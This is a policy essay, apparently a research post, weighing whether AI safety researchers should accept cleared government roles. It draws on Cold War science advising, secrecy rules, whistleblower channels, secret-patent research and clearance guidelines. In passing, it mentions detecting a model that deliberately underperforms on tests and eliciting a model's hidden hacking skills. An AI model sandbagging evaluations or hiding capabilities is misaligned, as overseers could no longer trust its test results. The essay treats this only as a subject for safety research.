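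On nuclear testing, PSAC advised two presidents who already agreed with it, since Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted a test ban. Whenever talks with the Soviet Union looked promising, experts at the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission predicted disaster. Primack and von Hippel credit PSAC with helping both presidents resist these warnings. The committee never got the comprehensive ban that Eisenhower wanted, but in 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to a narrower treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

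PSAC's share of the credit for that treaty is uncertain, because there were other pressures for it. In 1954, fallout from an American test made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat severely ill. The chemist Linus Pauling and his allies later collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric tests. Volunteers in St Louis gathered 320,000 baby teeth and found radioactive strontium in them. Then the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments. Most likely, public pressure made a treaty attractive and PSAC gave Kennedy the technical confidence to sign one.

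Access alone achieved much less on the Soviet side. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov told Khrushchev in person that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

A small technical question mattered in PSAC's work on biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked for a panel on the subject. Nixon then renounced all offensive biological weapons research, which went further than the panel expected. The panel asked how this applied to toxins, poisons that living things produce but that are not themselves alive, and Nixon extended the ban to cover them. Garwin says the panel's technical considerations were a small part of what was going on.

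The committee could have influence without using secret information. In 1962 Garwin handed colleagues copies of Rachel Carson's *New Yorker* articles on pesticides and urged them to investigate. Kennedy released the resulting report in May 1963 and told agencies to act on it. But the Agriculture Department sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a persistent pesticide over the panel's vigorous objections, and the worst commercial uses continued for about another decade. Primack and von Hippel call the report a success, but they doubt that the government would have looked at the problem without Carson, an outsider.

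In 1969 Garwin wrote that three PSAC panels had worked intensively on the Vietnam War, but that Chester Cooper, who handled Vietnam on the White House national security staff and worked in the same building as PSAC, did not know it existed.

### JASON and the Vietnam War

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who spend part of each summer working on problems for the Pentagon. In the spring of 1966 one member, Freeman Dyson, overheard a senior Pentagon official say that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". The official had access to President Johnson, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Others involved in the study recalled repeated talk of using small nuclear weapons to block mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos.

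In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and two colleagues evaluated the military consequences of using such weapons in the region. They also considered nuclear attacks on American forces, with appendices on a helicopter base and the harbour at Da Nang. They concluded that the weapons offered no military advantage worth the political damage, as Kucia reported in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* when the study came out in 2003.

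Nobody has shown that the study reached Johnson or changed an official's mind. The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the official who suggested it may have been joking, and Johnson had other strong reasons not to start a nuclear war. Still, the scientists were clearly well placed to stop a bad idea early if anyone was serious about it.

The study's four authors could not defend themselves for 37 years because it was classified. People knew its title and who had written it, and some assumed that JASON had recommended nuclear attacks. Weinberg, one of the four, wrote in *What is JASON?* that he could not explain what was in the study while it stayed classified.

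A second JASON study that summer had a clearer effect, though not the one the scientists wanted. They argued that bombing North Vietnam did not work. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed and attached their conclusions to a memo opposing more bombing, but Johnson was not persuaded. In a related proposal, the scientists had offered an electronic barrier to stop supplies moving south as a better option than bombing. The Pentagon adopted part of that proposal but continued the bombing.

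One leader of the study was so bitter that he resigned from all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he told Primack and von Hippel, who quote him in *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974). Someone who gives an agency two linked proposals should expect it to adopt only the one it likes.

### When advice failed until scientists went public

*Advice and Dissent* is the best-known argument against relying on confidential advice. Primack and von Hippel studied several technological controversies, including missile defence, pesticides, nuclear power and a supersonic airliner. They found that in every case officials had ignored or misrepresented much of the most important technical advice. Public information and scientists' public activities influenced the outcomes more than private advice did.

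In 1969 the government was paying Boeing to develop a passenger plane, the supersonic transport. Nixon commissioned a review that year from a panel led by Garwin, and the panel recommended ending the programme. Nixon went ahead with the programme that September and kept the panel's report secret. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had also opposed the plane in writing. In 1970 DuBridge began supporting it and told a congressman, "I am a soldier."

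When congressional committees invited Garwin to testify, he told them the supersonic airliner would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He also wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the project. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 against more money, and the programme ended the following spring.

Garwin had plenty of help. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, the historian David Suisman gives the main credit to the movement against sonic booms, the shock waves that supersonic planes make. In 1969 a congressman got other critical reviews released, but publication alone barely changed that year's vote. According to Primack and von Hippel, the votes changed after newspapers, environmental groups and the 1970 elections made the plane a national issue.

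Missile defence took a similar course, although it involved real military secrets. Scientists had persuaded three presidents over a decade not to deploy a system, but they lost the argument in 1967 when the politics changed. That year McNamara brought every former presidential science adviser and every past and present Pentagon research director to the White House. All of them except John Foster, the research director at the time, told Johnson not to deploy the system. Johnson was worried about Republican attacks, and he approved a limited version that September.

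Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, then stopped working inside the government and opposed the system publicly. He said in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that he regarded the decision as political and saw no point in more technical arguments. Garwin and Hans Bethe, another senior adviser, explained in *Scientific American* how an enemy could fool the system with decoys. They had to press the Defense Department to clear the article.

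Members of Congress read the article partly because the Pentagon had infuriated residents by choosing to put nuclear-armed interceptors in American suburbs. In 1969 the Senate funded the first two sites only after the vice president broke a tie, and Nixon later used the system as a bargaining chip with the Soviet Union. The 1972 treaty and a 1974 protocol limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors. Wiesner told The Harvard Crimson that the fight had held the cost to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. He had fought on the winning side, so he may have overstated the savings.

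During the fight over the Safeguard antimissile system, officials repeatedly cited advisers in support of a system those advisers opposed. Asked in 1969 which independent scientists he had consulted, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for half an hour, and that he thought the deployment was unwise. The next year John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that a secret panel had found the equipment would do the job. Two of the panel's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to correct him. A month after they testified, the Pentagon released the report, in which the panel said a more cost-effective system was possible.

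In an earlier article, von Hippel and Primack (1972) described how the executive branch exploits its advisers for political advantage while concealing much of what they tell it. A cleared adviser's effect can therefore be negative. If a well-known AI safety researcher joins a classified review, officials can say that safety experts took part, and the researcher may not be free to reply that they objected.

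### Why Garwin could do both

Garwin's career is the best evidence that a scientist can be both a trusted insider and a public critic. He worked on spy satellites from 1960 to 1973, helped write Top Secret assessments of missile defence every year, and campaigned against two of the government's largest projects. Decades later he was still working on classified studies.

He had advantages that most people in cleared jobs lack. IBM paid his salary, so the government could not end his career by dropping him from a panel. He usually stuck to the engineering and did not accuse officials of lying. He also didn't need classified details to make his argument. Primack and von Hippel conclude from the missile debate that the public can discuss a weapon system's general capabilities without learning how its secret parts work.

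Before testifying on missile defence, PSAC members asked whether they should resign, and Nixon replied through DuBridge that they should stay. But other White House staff disliked the testimony, and Kissinger wrote on one memo, "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, and Garwin thinks the conflict over missile defence probably contributed. Garwin kept his own access, but speaking out may have helped deprive future presidents of scientific advice and other scientists of the chance to give it.

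A full-time NSA analyst would be in a much weaker position than Garwin was. A part-time consultant with a university job would be closer to his position, and a researcher who wants both kinds of influence should probably look for that arrangement.

### Judging what one adviser changed

A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because *Advice and Dissent* covers issues that had "erupted into national debates". If secret advice had stopped a foolish project in 1962, there would have been no national debate and no chapter about it. The book is therefore good evidence that confidential advice can fail badly, but weak evidence about how often it does.

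Classification makes it even harder to tell whether cleared scientists changed decisions. George Kistiakowsky, who advised Eisenhower, told The Harvard Crimson that the early fights of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) over military proposals took place entirely in secret. PSAC may have won some important ones. But much of the favourable evidence comes from former advisers, who have obvious reasons to remember their advice as wise and influential.

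Even a complete archive would not show what would have happened if someone else had held the job, which is the hardest thing to establish. Suppose a cleared researcher raises the chance of a good decision from 30% to 40%, and the next-best candidate would have raised it to 38%. The researcher has added two percentage points, not ten. If the next-best candidate would instead have told the boss what the boss wanted to hear, the researcher might have added all ten.

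Advisers often justify staying silent as a way to keep their influence. Primack and von Hippel take seriously the fear that a "yes man" will replace anyone who speaks out, but they also think that people overrate their future influence. An adviser sees how hard the current dispute is to win and imagines that the next will be easier, so they save their credibility until it is no longer useful. This seems right, and it is a good reason for researchers to decide, before taking a cleared job, what would make them leave.

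An individual expert makes the most difference where experts are scarce. An office with thirty good evaluators would probably catch an error without any one of them, but an office with two might not. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government must rebuild its AI expertise. That makes each additional expert more valuable, provided that senior officials want their advice, though a government that lets its experts go may have little interest in it.

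### AI policy since 2023

The public evidence on AI is much weaker than the evidence on nuclear weapons. The nuclear cases rest on declassified memos, congressional testimony and the recollections of people who no longer feared for their jobs. Most comparable material on AI does not yet exist or remains secret, so a cleared researcher may already have changed an important decision without the public knowing.

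The best public example so far is the nuclear classifier that government experts developed with Anthropic. It is good evidence that a clearance can be useful for AI safety, but the classifier changed what a company could do rather than what the government decided, and the key experts were specialists in nuclear weapons.

The NSA's benchmark is a better test of whether AI researchers can influence government decisions. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone from AI safety has helped design it, or whether the NSA director would accept a result inconvenient for the White House. Someone considering a job there can at least ask the hiring manager for an unclassified example of a technical objection that changed a decision.

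## What secrecy costs in public voice, judgment and shared knowledge

A cleared researcher can still criticise AI policy in public but can't use classified evidence to do it, and that limit lasts for life. Fewer people can check a cleared researcher's reasoning, and most other researchers can't build on the results. Someone who would otherwise publish from a university gives up far more than someone who would otherwise work under an AI company's confidentiality agreement.

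### Rules for every federal employee

Many limits that people blame on clearances apply to all federal staff. Ethics rules bar employees from using nonpublic information for private gain, and usually from taking outside pay for writing or speaking about their official duties. Agencies generally expect staff to get approval before talking to the press about their work. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties.

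The Hatch Act of 1939 limits federal employees' partisan activity, but most can still campaign for a candidate in their own time. Staff at the NSA, the CIA and several other security agencies can't take an active part in a partisan campaign even off duty, though they can vote, donate and express opinions. The limits depend on the agency, so a cleared official at the Energy Department may have more political freedom than one at the NSA.

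Government evaluators also handle AI companies' secrets, and a federal employee who discloses them without authorisation may be committing a crime. An evaluator at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, therefore can't simply post a model's test results online, even if none of them are classified. CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings.

Still, an uncleared evaluator can say much more after leaving than a cleared one can. Former officials could tell the Associated Press about CAISSI's new ties to the White House because the arrangement wasn't secret. They did ask for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, according to ABC News.

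### What a clearance adds

People who sign the nondisclosure agreement promise never to share classified information with anyone who isn't authorised to receive it. Those with access to SCI sign a second agreement. Judge Niemeyer notes in the federal appeals court ruling *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021) that both apply during employment "and at all times thereafter". A breach can lead to prison. The promise still holds after a leak, so an evaluator can't correct a newspaper's garbled account of their own test.

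Anyone who has had access to SCI has a lifelong duty to submit writing that describes SCI-related activities, even a novel, for prepublication review. The CIA reviews any writing that mentions intelligence activities on subjects where the author had classified access. The NSA's written rules are less demanding, since people writing privately may use unclassified information already approved for release and must submit a draft when they're in doubt. The timelines for review aren't binding, but the NSA's target is 25 days and the CIA's is generally 30. Defense Department authors should submit articles at least 10 working days before publication and books at least 30, though these aren't binding deadlines either.

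Five former employees challenged the government's prepublication review system in court in 2019. Timothy Edgar, who had worked on privacy for the Director of National Intelligence, waited about three months for a review of his book on surveillance. Mark Fallon, a former Defense Department employee, waited seven months. The CIA usually took less than two months to review Melvin Goodman's books but spent eleven months on the latest. Richard Immerman, a historian, appealed the cuts to his book and could then publish about 80% of what the agencies had removed, which suggests the first reviewers cut far more than they needed to.

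Edgar and Fallon also said the rules had stopped them from writing some pieces. No trial tested these accounts, because the courts dismissed the case. Niemeyer accepted that the rules could deter a reasonable person from speaking but upheld them, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

The delay may be worse for AI policy than for books about spies. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, lasted only 18 days. If a former NSA employee had submitted an article on the first day, it could still have been under review when the controls ended, even if the agency had met its own target for review. The Knight Institute, which helped bring the lawsuit, makes the same complaint about books and blog posts in *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*.

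A former official may nevertheless be more persuasive. Edgar told The Brown Daily Herald (*Watson scholar sues federal government over freedom of speech*, 2019) that review gives the government too much power over people who "have credibility to speak to national security issues". He seems right about both the power and the credibility. Congress will probably take a former NSA evaluator more seriously than a blogger on the claim that the agency has too few AI experts, and the evaluator can usually make that argument without secret evidence. Someone whose main message is that a particular model is dangerous gains much less from having held such a role.

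### One dangerous test result

Suppose an NSA evaluator finds that a new model can break into the systems that run water plants. Officials classify the result and give the developer only a vague summary. The developer then announces that the model is safe.

The evaluator can't publish the score, the threshold or the test questions. They also can't tell a journalist that the announcement is wrong, or warn a friend at the company who isn't authorised to hear it. They can tell their superiors and other cleared people who need to know. With any approval the agency requires, they can also write that AI models are becoming dangerously good at hacking, cite experiments that universities and companies have published, and argue that the government should release more of its own results.

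Even that is risky if readers know where the author works. If an NSA evaluator suddenly published an article about water plants, it would be a strong hint, so a careful evaluator might choose a vaguer subject or write nothing.

They could also challenge the classification. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and encourages people with access to object when they think something shouldn't be secret. A challenge might get the general finding declassified while the test questions stayed classified. But the agency considers the challenge first, and it could reasonably reply that naming the weakness would help attackers.

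### Inspectors general and the intelligence committees

An evaluator whose superiors ignore them can go to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct and waste inside the government, or use a legal procedure to reach Congress. The Intelligence Community Inspector General tells staff and contractors that they may disclose matters of "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees. The legal definition of that term covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

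That exclusion could matter a lot for AI safety, because many disputes about AI risk are over whether a known risk is acceptable. The evaluator would probably have a valid complaint if an official falsely told Congress that the model had failed to break into anything, but might not if the NSA's director read the correct result and thought the risk acceptable.

The procedure can be slow. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, but it didn't reach eight senior members of Congress until February 2026. In a letter to Gabbard, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) said she had blamed the delay partly on a lawyer who never told her about a required step. Lawmakers received a heavily redacted copy of the complaint, and Gabbard's office cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the underlying intelligence report.

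The complaint may have been weak. Gabbard's office told the Associated Press that the inspector general's office had found it not credible (*Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, 2026). Newsday reported that a new inspector general, Christopher Fox, said he wouldn't have called it urgent but passed it on out of respect for his predecessor's decision. However, the law lets an employee approach the committees even after an inspector general rejects a complaint. In nine months, an AI developer could easily have replaced the model that the evaluator was worried about.

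The inspectors general have also become less secure. By June 2026, President Trump had fired nearly 20 of them, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*

Congress may be more receptive in 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee, plans to investigate the firing of intelligence staff, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). Committee members can question the NSA's director in private or try to cut a programme's budget, but they would still have trouble telling the public what the evaluator had found.

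### Why it's harder to resign in protest

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The two can strengthen each other, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might quit, especially if the resignation would embarrass those managers.

Secrecy removes much of the embarrassment a resignation can cause. If the evaluator resigns over the water-plant result, outsiders see only that a government employee has changed jobs. The evaluator's superiors know this in advance, so threatening to resign gives the evaluator less leverage. The evaluator could attract attention by saying publicly that they left over something they can't discuss, but a journalist couldn't check the claim and an official could easily dismiss it as a personal grievance.

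Jan Leike was in a stronger position when he resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety research in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and other people who had left the company could support or dispute what he said. The scientists who publicly opposed missile defence had a similar advantage because they could argue from physics that anyone could check.

A cleared person's resignation can still influence colleagues who know the reason, and it hurts an office that has only two or three AI experts. But leaving may get harder with time. In remarks kept by the National Security Archive, Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, said that cleared people fear for their careers and that being trusted with secrets becomes part of their identity. Hirschman noticed a related problem: officials who opposed the war could always tell themselves that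 things would go even worse if they left.

### AI companies keep secrets too

Most researchers who could get an NSA job could also work at an AI company, where they wouldn't be free to publish either. Companies decide which safety results to release and treat much of their research as a trade secret. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice, but those who had signed and kept quiet until then had given up more, at least on paper, than former NSA employees, who are free to say that the agency is badly run.

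| Researcher's job | Limits while employed | Limits after leaving | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or nonprofit | Agreements with funders and companies | Much the same | Lost funding or access |
| AI company | Company approves publications and keeps many results confidential | Confidentiality continues; some exit agreements forbid criticism | Lawsuit, lost equity |
| CAISSI, unclassified post | Ethics rules, press approval, company secrets | Mostly company secrets | Dismissal; prosecution over company secrets |
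| NSA | All the limits on federal staff, plus classification | Secrecy for life, and often review | Lost clearance, prosecution, prison |

Penalties affect what people disclose as much as the rules do. Company employees often talk to reporters despite confidentiality agreements, because they usually risk only a lawsuit or their job. Since January 2026, a California law has also protected some AI company staff who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities. The public therefore learns about many disputes that the companies never announced.

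A company researcher who moves to the NSA may lose few publications. The bigger loss is the freedom to explain what went wrong after leaving. For a university researcher, both losses are large.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, about to enter the White House, asked Daniel Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg, who had worked on the war for the Pentagon and the research institute RAND, also warned him about the fifteen or twenty special clearances above Top Secret that he would soon receive. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*.

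Ellsberg said Kissinger would first be thrilled by the new information, then feel like a fool for having written about government policy without it. After about two weeks, he would think everyone else was a fool. It would take him another two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong.

By then, Ellsberg told him, he would be "incapable of learning from most people in the world" because they lacked his clearances. Whenever an outside expert gave him advice, he would wonder whether they would say the same if they knew what he knew. This is exhausting, so he would stop listening. He would also have to hide what he knew, so he would spend conversations trying to manage what the other person believed.

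This is Ellsberg's own account, published more than thirty years later, and a reviewer in The Nation ("Who Will Tell the People?") questioned his view of his dealings with other people. But Ellsberg said he had seen the effect in himself as well as in his bosses, and his explanation doesn't depend on Kissinger's reaction.

Part of the problem is arrogance, which a modest person might avoid. The rest affects modest people too, because outsiders can't find mistakes in evidence they aren't allowed to see. An analyst might, for example, read a classified report that a Chinese company has matched the best American model using only 5,000 smuggled chips. An engineer who trains such models might see at once that so few chips would have needed many years, but the analyst can't show them the report. The analyst might be able to ask, in general terms, how many chips such a model requires. But they'd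 think to ask only if they already doubted the number, and outside help is most useful for mistakes the analyst hasn't noticed.

Cleared colleagues can catch some of these mistakes if enough of them understand AI, have a need to know and feel safe to disagree. Himes told Reuters that analysts hesitate to write on controversial topics, and he cited an official survey in which staff reported political pressure in 2025, according to The Straits Times. At least two of the analysts the administration fired had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. Himes is a Democrat preparing to investigate a Republican administration, so he has a motive to stress the problem. If he's right, though, the few people who could correct a bad classified assessment of Chinese AI may keep quiet.

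### Do secrets improve judgment?

Nobody seems to have tested Ellsberg's whole claim, which would require measuring how well people listened before and after they received clearances. Some research is relevant to parts of it.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people judge secret information. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. Another used two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on a sale of fighter jets. The researchers randomly described one as previously classified and the other as always public. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, most people thought whichever paper was labeled classified was more accurate and better reasoned.

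These experiments measured first impressions, and analysts who read classified reports every day may learn to correct for the effect. But the effect could matter a lot in AI, where much of the best evidence is public. An analyst who trusts a vague secret report over a careful published test of a Chinese model would be worse informed than someone who had read only the test. Former officials may also benefit from the effect, because listeners could give hidden evidence more credit than it deserves.

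A second line of research compared cleared analysts with volunteers who had no classified information. The US intelligence agencies' research arm funded a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb, found that the two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets, in which participants trade on the outcome of events. One statistical method for combining the volunteers' forecasts beat the analysts' market, but a simple average of those forecasts was notably worse than the market. The review found that a popular claim that the best volunteers had beaten the analysts by 30% was misleading.

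Access to secrets gave the analysts no obvious advantage when both groups used similar methods. That fits Ellsberg's point about the limits of secret information, but it doesn't show that clearances damaged anyone's judgment. The analysts may have been answering questions outside their specialities, and much of the data is still classified. Secrets probably help more with questions about unreleased Chinese models than with those about elections, which newspapers cover well.

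A cleared researcher could test whether classified information improves their forecasts by writing one before opening a classified file and another afterwards, then seeing which was more accurate. Continuing to attend open seminars would also help. Researchers outside government have blind spots too, and AI safety has its own small circles of people who mostly agree, but critics can check the evidence behind their published claims and explain what is wrong with it.

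### Gross's study of secret patents

Other scientists can't cite, repeat or correct a result they have never seen. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross measured how this kind of secrecy affected American inventors during the Second World War.

In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order people to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. Patent examiners sent relevant applications to four government agencies, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. Inventors couldn't appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 wartime applications, including many on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled almost all of them on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy, were still in force at the end of the year.

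Gross compared patents that had been secret for different lengths of time. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would have been skewed because reviewers had picked out important inventions, and the secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Because secrecy had a common end date, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one from 1945 for only months. If secrecy itself did harm, the earlier secret patents should have done worse, relative to open patents from their own year, than the later ones.

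Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940, after these adjustments. In another estimate, they received about 1.65 times as many citations. Gross found no such pattern among applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, so it is less likely that something else about the inventions caused the difference.

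The gap appeared mainly in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed a round of follow-up work without suppressing the ideas permanently. Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved away from the affected technologies. This shift lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts.

Gross also found signs that secrecy kept information from spreading. He took new technical words, such as "radar" and "fission", from the titles of secret patents and tracked them through other patents and millions of scanned books. Their use jumped only after the secrecy orders ended in 1945, according to his summary of the study.

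### How much of this applies to AI safety

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for government research contractors, which may be the most useful result for AI safety. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so the people most likely to build on an invention could sometimes see it. Secrecy may therefore do little harm when the researchers who need a finding already have access to it.

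Universities, nonprofits and companies do most AI safety research, largely with uncleared staff, so classified results would not reach most of the people who could use them. If an NSA team found a reliable way to tell when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test and kept it classified, almost everyone who could use or improve the method would have to rediscover it. Secrecy may be less of a barrier in some nuclear weapons work, where most of the experts have clearances.

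A delay of three or four years would also do much more harm in AI than it did in synthetic rubber, because a safety method designed for the models of 2022 may not work on those of 2026. But many teams study the same models, so someone else might rediscover a classified method within months.

Other parts of the study apply poorly to AI safety researchers in government. The secrecy orders also withheld patent rights and stopped inventors from selling their products. Those restrictions probably explain much of why companies changed direction, but they aren't a problem for a salaried government scientist. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so the citations show which inventions were closely related rather than who learned from whom. The study supports a general worry about secret research but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI.

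Secrecy probably does the most harm when it covers methods and the least when it covers individual test scores, which soon go out of date. A researcher who spends five years on classified methods also has little published work to show the next employer, however good the research was.

Some findings should stay secret wherever the researcher works. A responsible university wouldn't immediately publish the details of a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards, or of hundreds of unfixed software flaws. A cleared job has little downside in such cases and may help, because the researcher can give the details to people who can act on them.

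It is difficult to decide whether to publish findings that would help both attackers and defenders, such as a better way to draw out a model's hidden hacking skills. A university researcher can show a draft to a few trusted colleagues, remove the most dangerous parts and publish the rest. An NSA researcher can recommend the same thing, but officials decide whether to release any of it and may never have to explain a refusal to anyone outside the government.

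## How vetting treats public writing on AI risk and community ties

Pessimistic writing about AI is unlikely, by itself, to make anyone lose or be refused a US security clearance. Recent drug use, close foreign ties and especially false answers on the form are much greater risks. But the rules do cover some things that AI safety researchers write or do, such as arguing that insiders should leak secrets or breaking the law at a protest. Adjudicators also have wide discretion, and a refused applicant has little chance of overturning their decision in court.

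### The standard and the whole-person rule

The 13 adjudicative guidelines come from the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the role that sets clearance policy. Each guideline states a concern, then lists conditions that could disqualify someone and conditions that could mitigate the concern. An agency may approve someone only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and so against the applicant.

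Under the whole-person rule, adjudicators weigh all the reliable information they have, good and bad. They consider how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, the person's age and motives at the time, whether the person has changed, whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them, and whether it is likely to happen again. Adjudicators can refuse a clearance over a single serious problem, or over several small ones even if none would matter much alone.

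An adjudicator may ask whether an applicant would repeat past misconduct. Someone who shoplifted at 19 can say they have grown up, but the question is harder for people who acted on principle. Someone who blocked a doorway to slow down AI development may still think it was right, and saying they would do it again may concern the adjudicator.

### Why candour weighs so much

Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers poor judgment, dishonesty and unwillingness to follow rules. People who refuse to cooperate with vetting, or to answer lawful questions truthfully, will normally be turned down. Deliberately leaving a relevant fact off the form can also disqualify them. It helps if they correct the omission promptly, before anyone confronts them. It may also help if they left the fact out on the advice of a lawyer or security adviser and then cooperated fully, but the guideline doesn't list advice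 from a friend.

Investigators have good reasons to emphasize candor. They can check only a small part of someone's life, so they depend heavily on the person's own account. A foreign intelligence service can use a secret to blackmail the person keeping it. And someone who lies to a security officer to get a job may also lie about a mistake with classified documents.

OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), the old form, warns that knowingly hiding or falsifying an important fact is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The government keeps the completed form permanently and may compare it with later ones. A passage addressed to current federal employees says the government will not use their truthful answers about drugs, computer misuse or associations as evidence against them in a later criminal case.

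Researchers who write a lot in public have more chances to contradict themselves on the clearance form. If a researcher said on a podcast last year that they had taken LSD and then denies any drug use on the form, the lie will probably hurt their application more than the drug use.

Guideline E also covers people who broke confidentiality in earlier jobs, including by releasing a company's proprietary information. A former AI company employee who published internal documents to expose a safety problem can expect hard questions, even if other researchers admired the disclosure. Someone who criticised the same company without using confidential material has much less to explain.

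### Pessimistic essays and calls for a halt

Guideline A deals with allegiance to the United States. The concern is that someone might act against the country or put another country's interests first. Disqualifying conditions include:

- taking part in, supporting or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States
- associating or sympathising with people who do these things
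- associating or sympathising with people or groups that use force, or other illegal means, to influence the government, obstruct officials, take revenge on the government or stop others from exercising their rights

An applicant can mitigate the concern by showing that they didn't know about a group's unlawful aims and left when they found out. They can also mitigate it by showing that their involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest, or that it was too long ago to be strong evidence about them now.

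None of this covers a prediction that AI will kill everyone or a call for a law against training larger models, which are lawful opinions about public policy. An essay that says governments should enforce an AI treaty by bombing illegal data centres is still policy advice, though an investigator might want to discuss it. But an essay that urges readers to burn down data centres themselves advocates violent crime.

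Effective altruism may also come up, because many of its supporters value the welfare of people in all countries equally. That is different from preferring another country to the United States. But an applicant who has advocated in writing for giving American model weights to China to preserve a balance of power would have a serious problem under Guideline A.

For a clearance application, the most damaging thing many pessimistic writers could have published is probably a post arguing that officials who see evidence of AI danger have a duty to leak it. The post would be legal, but the adjudicator has to predict whether the applicant will keep secrets. An applicant who no longer holds that view should be ready to explain why, and one who still does probably shouldn't apply.

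### Arrests at protests

A lawful march for a pause in AI development shouldn't be a problem, but Guideline A covers more than violence. Someone who trespasses in a congressional office to demand an AI treaty is using illegal means to influence the government, even if the protest is peaceful. Read literally, the guideline also covers people who sympathise with groups that do this.

An adjudicator would more likely treat an ordinary protest arrest under Guideline J, on criminal conduct, which covers credible evidence of a crime even if prosecutors never charged anyone. The passage of time, unusual circumstances and a good record since then all help the applicant. Walsh and colleagues stress in their RAND guide for applicants that an arrest or conviction doesn't automatically rule someone out, but that applicants must report some arrests even if a court later dismissed or expunged the case.

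In 2025 police arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. One such arrest several years ago would probably be manageable if the applicant fully reported it. Several recent arrests and a public promise to continue would be much harder to mitigate, because the promise would show that the applicant intends to keep breaking the law.

### What applicants must say about associations

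Section 29 of the old form asks about terrorism, attempts to overthrow the government by force, and groups that use violence to stop people from exercising their rights. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer, points out on ClearanceJobs that the questions use careful legal phrases such as "specific intent" because the First Amendment protects a wide range of speech and association. Belonging to an effective altruism group, posting on an AI safety forum or campaigning lawfully for a pause doesn't require a "yes" answer.

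Falsely answering "no" to a vetting question can itself be a crime. A cleared employee at the Philadelphia Navy Yard was indicted for allegedly hiding his membership in a white supremacist group, according to ClearanceJobs' *Extremist Groups and Your Clearance* (2020).

Section 29's questions are narrower than Guideline A, so even after a truthful "no" to all of them, investigators can still ask about illegal but nonviolent protest, or about any other association that might suggest a person is unreliable or disloyal. INSA (2023), an association of intelligence contractors and professionals, wanted the form itself to go further. It said the old questions about anti-government groups were too vague to produce the information agencies needed.

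OPM's *Non-substantive Change Request* (April 2025) removed a question about sex from the form's replacement and made small edits elsewhere to comply with an executive order on gender. Those edits matter little for AI researchers.

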